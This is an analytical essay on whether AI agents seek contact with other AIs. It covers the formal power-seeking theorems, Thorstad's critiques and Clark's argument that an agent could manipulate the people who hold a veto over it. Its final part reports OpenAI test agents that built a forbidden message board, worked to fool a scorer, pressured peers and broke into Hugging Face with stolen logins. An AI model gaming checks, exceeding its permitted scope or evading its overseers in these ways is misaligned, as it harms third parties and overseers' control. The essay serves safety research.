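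Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would look for the danger mainly in accidents like these and in misuse by people. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that thinking of AI as humanlike leads us to choose different and worse safeguards. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning we do not know whether the true risk is above zero. They favour defences at the point where harm would happen, such as better email filters and stronger computer security, over relying on models to refuse to do harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against giving speculative risks a low priority, and against the idea that people can keep AI systems under control without aligning them.

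These defences work equally well whether the agent is playing a role or acting on a drive, as long as it makes one attempt and stops. The difference matters when the agent meets an obstacle. If its message fails to send, an agent continuing a story about loneliness may write a sad paragraph, whereas an agent with a drive for contact would look for another way to send it. But a role can also include persistence, since many machines in fiction refuse to give up.

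Stories about AI could also become self-fulfilling. Shanahan and colleagues warn that models learn from films and novels in which machines turn on people to survive. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were meant to influence future models, and recommends that companies leave such material out of training. Brach and colleagues tested a related worry by training a model on Moltbook posts. Its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19%. When they trained it on the same amount of Reddit text instead, the score fell to 21%, so posts by AI agents did little more damage than posts by people. The experiment did not measure whether the model became more likely to seek contact with other AIs.

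### Telling a role from a drive

A model with a drive for contact, rather than a role that calls for it, would tend to seek contact whichever character it was playing. Researchers could help distinguish the two by testing whether the tendency persists when the prompt changes, whether the model will give something up for contact, and whether it seeks contact when nothing in the conversation suggests it.

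Claude's statements about itself are not consistent across prompts. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, found that small changes in wording could lead it to insist that it was a person or to describe itself as a sophisticated pattern-matcher. A model might have a lasting drive even if its statements are inconsistent, so comparing its behavior under different prompts would be a better test than comparing its statements.

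To measure how much an agent values contact, researchers could let it message another copy when doing so makes it less likely to complete its task. If the agent completes the task 90% of the time, and sending a message that can't help would reduce this to 80%, an agent that keeps sending the message values contact at least as much as a 10-percentage-point higher chance of success. None of the studies of Claude's conversations, the spreading personas or Moltbook required a model to give up anything for contact. Anthropic has used a similar method for other preferences. It let Claude choose between pairs of options, including doing nothing, and Claude ranked 87% of harmful tasks below doing nothing. Claude also tended to end conversations with simulated users who asked for harmful content. These choices are some evidence that Claude is averse to harm, but there is not yet similar evidence for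 its apparent interest in other AIs.

Testing models without the theme would also separate a drive from the instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments predict.

| Explanation | Prompt about lonely AIs, contact useless for the task | Ordinary prompt, contact useful | Ordinary prompt, contact useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role called up by the prompt | Seeks contact | Does not | Does not |
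| Instrumental goal | Does not | Seeks contact | Does not |
| Drive for contact | Seeks contact | Seeks contact | Seeks contact |

Real agents may combine these patterns, and critics of contrived test scenarios complain that a prompt can suggest a story without stating it. Still, the table shows that the role-play view does little to weaken the main argument for conflict, which doesn't require an agent to be lonely. The role-play view explains what happens when the prompt supplies the theme, but the main argument is about agents with ordinary prompts and a use for contact, such as the OpenAI agents that had no such story to continue and still sought help with an impossible task.

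Training could also make a character so stable that it sought contact under every prompt, even when it had to give something up to do so. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a model's actions have real effects, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to seem unimportant. Carlsmith counts a system as having goals if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as if it pursued objectives. By that standard, a model with such a stable character would have a goal, even if it had first learned it from a story.

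## What the proofs about power show

The argument for conflict begins with the claim that contact is useful for most goals because it gives an agent more power to achieve them. Several researchers have tried to prove the part about power mathematically. They assume that we know almost nothing about what an agent wants, and a simple counting example shows how a proof can still reach a conclusion.

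Suppose an agent can bring about any one of three outcomes. If it contacts another system, it can still bring about any of these, and a fourth as well. Contact is free, and the agent doesn't care about it for its own sake. Since we don't know the agent's goals, we treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. With a probability of 1/4, the new outcome is its favourite and it makes contact. Otherwise its favourite is one it could reach anyway, so it is indifferent to contact and picks at random. Its chance of making contact is:

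1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8

Most random agents therefore make contact, though only a quarter of all the agents gain anything from it. But if contact uses up even a little of something the agent values, all the indifferent agents decline, and the probability of contact falls from 5/8 to at most 1/4. If the agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, and making contact subtracts 0.05 from that value, the probability is about 20%.

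Most agents can still prefer contact that carries a small penalty if it adds many outcomes. If contact adds nine outcomes to the original three, the best outcome is one of the new ones with probability 9/12, so a tiny penalty leaves the chance of contact close to 75%.

### Power as the average value of a position

The best-known proofs are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and the probability of moving to any other state depends only on the current state and that action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. Later rewards count for less, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, a reward two steps away counts for 81%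 of its full value. An optimal agent follows whichever plan has the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from the state − reward for the state itself)

The subtraction removes the reward that the agent gets for being in its current state, which it can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

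In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. The reward for each state is assumed to be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so its power there is 1/2, the average of one random reward. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in either of two states, so its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. To keep collecting the other state's reward, it has to keep leaving and coming back. If γ is 0.5, its power in the state where it can stay is about 0.61.

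This notion of power is very broad. Turner and colleagues apply it to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal robots tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would leave them with fewer options, so leaving the vase alone counts as seeking power under this definition.

### What "most" goals means

The figures above depend on how likely each reward function is. For example, if an agent cares only about being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. To avoid relying on one set of probabilities, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one side if, for every starting function, at least as many of these rearrangements favour that side as favour the other.

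Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a room where it can settle in state A or state B, and the rewards for shutdown, A and B are 3, 1 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign them. The room is the better choice in the four where A or B has the 3, and shutdown is better in the other two. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, there are only three distinct ways to assign them. The room is better when shutdown has the 0, and the other two are ties because the agent can get 1 either way.

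The proof pairs each relabelling that favours shutdown with a different one that favours the room, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and state A. The relabellings that favour shutdown can therefore never outnumber those that favour the room.

Two theorems extend this reasoning to larger models. The first shows that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if its options include a relabelled copy of the other's options. The second shows that an action leading to the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as one leading to the smaller set, provided the agent can't reach those options in some other way. If the larger set also includes an extra option that is best for some goal, the action leading to that set is optimal more often.

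These theorems apply to contact with other systems or people if the agent can still do everything it could have done alone. They no longer apply if people might discover the contact and shut the agent down, because the agent then risks losing the options it started with.

Turner and colleagues accept that real environments will often fail to meet the conditions of these two theorems, and they also prove a result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. Such an agent does best by ending up in the state with the highest reward. If there are 1,000 states in which it could stay forever, all with different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in only 1 of every 1,000 relabellings. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even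 though most have nothing to do with the game's real scoring.

These results cover optimal agents in finite models where the agent can observe everything. Real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see everything, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power, in their sense, leads an agent to disempower others.

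An earlier model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, deals with resources directly. As Thorstad describes it, an agent moves resources between regions of a universe and adds up how much it values the state of each region. It takes resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever this helps it elsewhere, and from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. For example, if it could lose at most 5 points in the region where people live and gain 8 by using their resources elsewhere, it takes them. Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow towards people. The model describes what happens if an agent cares too little about people, but gives no reason to expect that an agent will care too little.

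### Agents with random goals

Tarsney proves results that do not depend on adding up rewards over time. In his model, a series of choices and chance events leads an agent to a final outcome. Each plan the agent could follow amounts to a lottery, which gives every outcome a probability. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its utility function. Any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same assignment with some of the values swapped around. No pattern of values is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally good, it picks at random. He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. When a random agent chooses between more of something and less of it, that thing is:

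- weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose more;
- strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more;
- absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1.

In the simplest case, called inclusion, one position has more power than another because it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Proposition 1 proves that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The opening count is an example, since 5/8 is more than half but less than 1.

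Power by interiority is more demanding, because it requires the range of lotteries to grow in every direction. Suppose an agent can pick any one of three outcomes and achieve it with probability 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. With outside help, these figures become 0.8 and 0.1. The help improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants, as long as it prefers some outcome to another. Proposition 2 shows that power by interiority is absolutely convergent.

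Every such agent will also accept some risk to gain this kind of power. Suppose that seeking help brings about the agent's least favourite outcome with probability *p*. If the agent values its favourite at 1 and the other two at 0, the numbers are the same as in the earlier worked example, and it seeks help when *p* is below 0.25. If it instead values its second choice at 0.9, it can expect 0.78 on its own and 0.89 with help, so it accepts a risk of only about 12%. Tarsney does not calculate how much risk a typical agent would accept, though he thinks this would be the most interesting thing to work out.

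Few real choices fit either definition, because choosing one thing usually rules out another. Tarsney therefore also considers a looser definition, on which a position has more power if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries and something extra. Proposition 3 establishes that power in this looser sense is only weakly convergent. His example is a choice between going up and going down:

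| Choice | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, plan A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, plan B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers two plans, and plan A is a relabelled copy of the only plan available by going up. But an agent always goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and always goes down if it has the opposite preference. A random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra plan doesn't change any agent's choice, because it is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it.

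### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that some options can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can work with one of two allies. The first can rule out any outcome the agent names, leaving the other three equally likely. The second can raise the probability of any outcome the agent names to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the agent's expected utility with each ally.

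| Agent | Ally that rules out an outcome | Ally that favours an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers the first ally, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the second. Which ally most agents would choose depends on how many agents are of each type, and Tarsney's definition of a random agent doesn't specify that.

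This problem largely disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can be in a better position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. In the example, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents. The agent that is hard to please can get only 1/2 from its better ally, so if failure is worth 0, it would gamble on absolute power whenever the chance of success is above 50%. The agent that is easy to please already gets 1 from the first ally, so it has no reason to gamble.

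Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where many parties limit one another. Most contact happens in the second kind of world. An agent that messages another system may gain advice or computing time but lose its users' trust, and the proofs do not settle whether most agents would send the message. The proofs are more informative about a system that could take over the world, unless the attempt would have serious drawbacks for the system or its prospects are already good without a takeover.

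Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. But he leaves it to others to prove when an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower someone else.

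### The biases of random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also begins with random goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that, before we learn anything about her, we expect her to like every possible future equally. He also assumes that she is equally likely to like a future more or less than we expect, and that we can't infer how much she likes one future from how much she likes another.

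If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either. In the opening count, contact had a probability of 5/8 instead, partly because the agent there didn't care how it reached an outcome. Gallow allows Sia to care. If she mainly wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, she may not want to take time off to deal with anyone else. Reaching an outcome with contact is then a different future from reaching it without.

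Even so, Sia has some bias towards contact if it lets her make more choices later. In the opening example, four of her plans begin with contact and three do not. If she is certain what each plan would lead to, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so the probability that she makes contact is 4/7, or about 57%. Gallow finds three biases, including this one towards acts that allow more choices later.

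Sia is also biased towards acts that leave less to chance, at least when she has three or more options. An uncertain act mixes good and bad results, so its expected value tends to be middling. A predictable act is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

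Finally, he finds a bias towards preserving her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this finding, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better reasoning. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she will choose once she is cleverer. If she is very disruptive, staying alive may also leave more to chance than dying would. Contact may do the same, since an agent that asks a stranger for advice usually doesn't know what it will hear. But contact may also give the agent more choices, and then the bias towards having more choices works against the bias towards leaving less to chance. In comments on his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger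 in a particular decision.

Gallow also warns that we can define power in a way that makes its usefulness trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue one's goals without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects AI systems to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but not empty. An agent will give something up for power by interiority, and his definitions also cover more specific aims such as survival and information. He accepts that they involve a good deal of idealisation.

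Some people expect the drawbacks of gaining power to shrink as AI systems become more capable. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say that the drawbacks will be small for Sia without assuming something about her desires. This objection is good for dislikes, such as an aversion to deceiving people, but weaker for time and effort, because a faster system can send a message in less time regardless of what it wants.

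The most doubtful part of Gallow's model is its assumption that Sia's attitudes to different futures are unrelated. An agent that likes a future with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. If similar futures have similar values, a resource that helps to bring about many similar futures may be more attractive than his results suggest. Gallow agrees that his probabilities are the natural target for objections, but he wants critics to propose alternatives.

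### Thorstad's challenges

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues, even if correct, do not show that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad first objects to what he calls premise shifting. The theorems suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to take over the world, but not why it would try. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that an agent might lose options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

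Thorstad's earlier paper adds that disempowerment can mean several things. He cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes between AI systems having illegitimate power over people, people being unable to build flourishing lives, and people losing their influence over civilisation's major decisions. An agent could avoid shutdown without causing any of these.

A defender of the theorems could accept all this and draw a narrower conclusion. When an agent makes unauthorized contact, people may need to switch it off. If it resists, it is in conflict with them, even if it does not want to rule anyone.

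Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run reward can stay forever in any of nine working states or in shutdown. If all ten rewards are different, shutdown has the highest in one of every ten relabellings. Thorstad then replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states, there are now 100 states, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in 91% of relabellings. We should then expect most agents to choose Dreamland, by the same reasoning that led us to expect most to resist shutdown.

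If Turner and colleagues accept this conclusion, they must also accept that offering agents a Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would realise that counting 40 sheep is much like counting 41, and would value all 91 Dreamland states about equally. Dreamland would then count as a single state again, with a 1 in 10 chance of being best. But then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what agents will do, and we can't infer much from a model that represents shutdown as only one state.

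The best reply is probably to accept that the agent would recognise that Dreamland is an illusion, and to count only differences that an agent might care about. An agent at work can affect many more of these than one in Dreamland, so most goals might still favour staying at work. This assumes that agents have goals about the outside world. That is reasonable for agents that companies build to write software or run businesses, but it is an assumption about what developers do and does not follow from the theorems. An actual Dreamland would also run on a computer that somebody could unplug, so an agent that wanted to stay there might have reason to protect the computer from people.

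Thorstad's remaining challenge is that relabelling is "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the best state in the left-hand room at 2 and the best state in the right-hand room at 1 will shut itself down. If the values of shutdown and the best right-hand state were swapped, it would go right, but this affects our prediction only if the agent could easily have had those values.

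Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them, or 75%. This doesn't mean that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making him any more dangerous.

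Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that their method counts every relabelling equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they worry that designers may struggle to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different rewards in training would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad responds that this goes well beyond anything they have proved.

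His challenge shows that the theorems can't be read as forecasts. It does less to show that AI systems are safe, because the comparison with a decent person assumes that training can give an AI something like decency, which those who fear catastrophe doubt.

### An argument from the goal itself

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid assuming that an agent's goal is random. Suppose the goal takes time to achieve, and people may cancel it or switch the agent off before it finishes. If the agent would certainly succeed without interference, and there is a 5% chance that people will stop it, its chance of success is 95%. Whatever the goal is, the agent would be more likely to achieve it if people were less likely to stop it.

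Clark doesn't need to count possible goals, because the conclusion follows from a goal's need for the agent to keep operating. Gallow's finding that random desires produce no general bias towards survival therefore doesn't undermine the argument. But the argument applies only to goals with that need, and an agent that will finish its task in the next minute has very little reason to protect its continued operation.

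The agent must also regard its goal as settled, by which Clark means that it sees no value in being corrected. An agent that makes mistakes might see value in correction. Suppose it makes a ruinous error in 10% of its attempts, and that people would repair every error but wrongly stop it in another 5%. It would succeed 95% of the time with oversight and 90% without, so it would have reason to help people keep their veto.

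Clark's main addition is that an agent that truly values human welfare would not destroy humanity, but might still make sure that nobody ever used the veto. It could do this by contacting the few people who hold the veto and persuading them or gaining control over them. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, any harm to those few counts for very little. Under Clark's assumptions, if controlling the overseers would recover 1% of the goal's value, concern for their welfare would deter the agent only if they made up at least 1% of the population. For a population of 8 billion, that is 80 million overseers. Clark admits that this comparison depends on one ratio being set to 1 without evidence. The result also depends on the agent valuing only total welfare, and an agent that objected to manipulating people would have another reason to stop.

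In answering Gallow, Clark concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". If an agent has no worthwhile way to make people less likely to stop it, it has only what Clark calls a regret. If it does have a way, it might obey people, make itself indispensable, influence them or remove them, depending on the drawbacks of each method. In the earlier worked example, too, the same incentive led to secret contact only when discovery was unlikely.

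### Trained goals are not random draws

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow all use random goals to represent our ignorance of what an agent will want, but developers do not choose an agent's goals at random. Tarsney acknowledges that real agents may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals only for the sake of argument, and thinks an agent trained for a task will probably want to do it.

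Training could make an agent more or less likely to seek contact. In the opening count, suppose the fourth outcome is a finished task, and training has made it the agent's favourite 70% of the time. If contact has no drawback for the agent, the chance of contact rises from 5/8 to 85%. If training has also given the agent a mild dislike of unsanctioned contact, the indifferent agents decline and the chance is at most 70%. A strong enough dislike would reduce it to zero. Developers want agents that finish difficult tasks and also respect limits, so they train for both, and no proof can establish which effect will be stronger.

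In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied a case closer to that of real developers, who know something about an agent's goals but not everything. As Clark summarises their work, they consider the set of goals compatible with an agent's training and argue that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Good behaviour in training rules out some goals, but it may leave open what the agent values in situations it has never met. But training may favour some of the remaining goals over others. For example, a model that has learned a general aversion to overriding people may carry it into new situations, even though many other goals would have fitted its training equally well.

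Gallow thinks that understanding the dangers of AI will take "less speculation and more careful empirical work". To study contact-seeking, researchers would observe what trained agents do when help is available but forbidden, and how their behaviour changes with how hard the task is and how likely they are to be caught.

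## What OpenAI's agents did when they found one another

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a forbidden way to exchange messages during a test that many of them could not pass. It happened by accident, so there was no comparison group and nobody controlled what the agents knew. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that work on AI safety, studied the long record of messages and written reasoning that the agents left. They published their findings on 26 August, and OpenAI published its own account the same day.

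The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof that it broke in. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It left out some of the safeguards that its public products have, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

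### How the contact began

The research model began leaving messages while OpenAI was still training it. OpenAI traces the first request to 12 May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, using the store as a message board.

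OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents using the board in late May. In late June, staff following up a security alert found it too, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by the agents crashed the store in early July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing before the leaders of its security response understood that the agents were communicating or why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

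The message board that led to the attack began on 8 July. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use could not reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same store, and it left a short request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first agent did not realise what it had started. It thought the others had discovered messaging for themselves, which was partly right, since other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours before.

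The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority, making up 6% of the total even if OpenAI launched only 20,000. METR found its transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so it cannot say how many of the rest looked for other agents and failed, never thought of it, or decided against it.

### Why the agents wanted help

In the earlier worked example, an agent gains most from forbidden contact when it has little chance of succeeding alone. OpenAI's figures fit this prediction well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Comparing the two groups task by task, an unsolved task was far more likely to come up:

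(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Need probably explains only part of the difference. An agent that solves its task stops work, while one that is stuck has more time to explore and so a better chance of finding help. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that this work did not raise their scores.

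The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there on how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
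| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Omohundro's account of resources and exploration fits the third and fourth rows well. An agent that became a main coordinator of the attack had no clear idea how the attack would help with its own task. It hoped to find records of earlier attempts, which it thought might be useful to others. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details for the group.

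METR's evidence suggests that most of the agents cared more about the scorer than about finding answers, and that they knew they were breaking the rules. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions.

Training may also explain why the agents sought contact. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board in July.

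The incident shows that a habit learned with an approved tool can carry over to situations where nobody has approved it, but not that an agent without such training would have worked out for itself that contact was useful. If the agents had used the board only out of habit, they would have discussed the easier tasks more often. The most likely explanation is that training taught them that other agents could help, and difficult tasks gave them a reason to use this knowledge.

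### Excitement, order and conflict

Many agents reacted to the board with delight. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote. They greeted technical breakthroughs in the same style, so their delight alone doesn't show that they wanted company. Several thought immediately about what the board could do for them, and one noted that others might already have solved its problem. Finding peers seems to have excited the agents much as finding a useful piece of software would.

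The agents organised themselves quickly. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder, but it was allowed to do much more work. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent decided to delegate and gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR traced 30 agents picked at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this agent.

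The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could ask others to hold off, veto a plan, or become the owner of a piece of work. In one team, only one member was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

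Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off, and suspected a reckless or malicious peer. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked others' work.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. The board offered no way to check who had written a message, so agents began to sign important ones with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Omohundro was right to predict that copies would not fully trust one another, but here the distrust led them to build better ways of cooperating.

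The role-play view explains some of this behaviour better than it explains the first request for help. Agents that arrived later read thousands of messages from others who were already calling themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". If Shanahan and colleagues are right, reading such messages would make an agent more likely to act as a loyal member of the team. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

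The newcomers may also have treated messages from peers as instructions. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead within six minutes. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents can manipulate one another, and lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the four main causes of the incident. The others were cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, and unauthorised communication.

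### Sacrifices for the group

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, so agents recruited others that had little of their allowance left to run them. One recruiter told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games. Another volunteer announced a risky experiment and never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

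Agents sometimes pressured one another to go through with these experiments. One had promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer reminded it of the promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining allowance, but that it should go on out of fairness. It seems to have gone ahead, although METR is not certain.

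Most of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, so their sacrifices were less generous than they look. Many had already seen their flag by cheating and believed that this disqualified them. They called this being "poisoned". Suppose such an agent still thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. If it volunteers, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain two. It will therefore volunteer if it cares about another agent's success at least 1% as much as its own (0.02 ÷ 2). If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to care at least 25% as much.

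The figures above are invented, but one agent reasoned similarly. It had thought of a way for agents to collect information about the scorer after submitting their answers, when they could no longer benefit from it themselves. Several others tried it. When its own turn came, the agent estimated that a more ambitious version had an over 10%, perhaps over 20%, chance of spoiling its result and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

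Agents also helped one another by regularly posting discoveries that were of no use in their own tasks, and some described this as altruistic. One agent reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair because others had tasks and deadlines too, but also noted that nobody had told the agents to help one another. METR found a few explicit exchanges of favours and saw no sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

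The agents were more generous than selfish traders would be, but they had unusually little reason to compete. Most of them were copies of one model, and one agent passing did not make another less likely to pass. They could also share a discovery without losing it. If only the ten highest scores had counted, they might have been much less generous. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs with conflicting goals would form an alliance, which the theory of bargaining among AIs does not settle either.

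This episode is even weaker evidence about whether AIs would trade with people. OpenAI had not offered the agents a deal or given them a good way to report that a task was impossible and stop. OpenAI now describes such tasks as lacking a "safe exit". Sharadin's argument suggests that many of these agents might have had no use for the board if they could have earned credit by showing that a task was broken.

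### What the agents knew and where they stopped

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. One acknowledged that it was out of scope, noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. The moral understanding that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stress did not stop this agent.

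A few agents held back. One decided that a peer's activity was malicious and kept out of it. Another realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but refrained because of the ethical risk, although it kept using its illegitimate access. A third found that it could send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and proposed on the board that it write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A peer vetoed the email as unwanted contact and an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent dropped the plan. METR thinks the agent that objected had probably also joined the attack.

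In the email case, the agents were more reluctant to write to one person than to break into a company. They may have learned a specific rule against tricking people, but no equally strong rule against this kind of hacking. But they weren't consistent. Some asked for access to private datasets through the website's normal procedure, and a few succeeded. One chose which stolen login to use for such a request partly because the account looked well established and so more likely to be approved.

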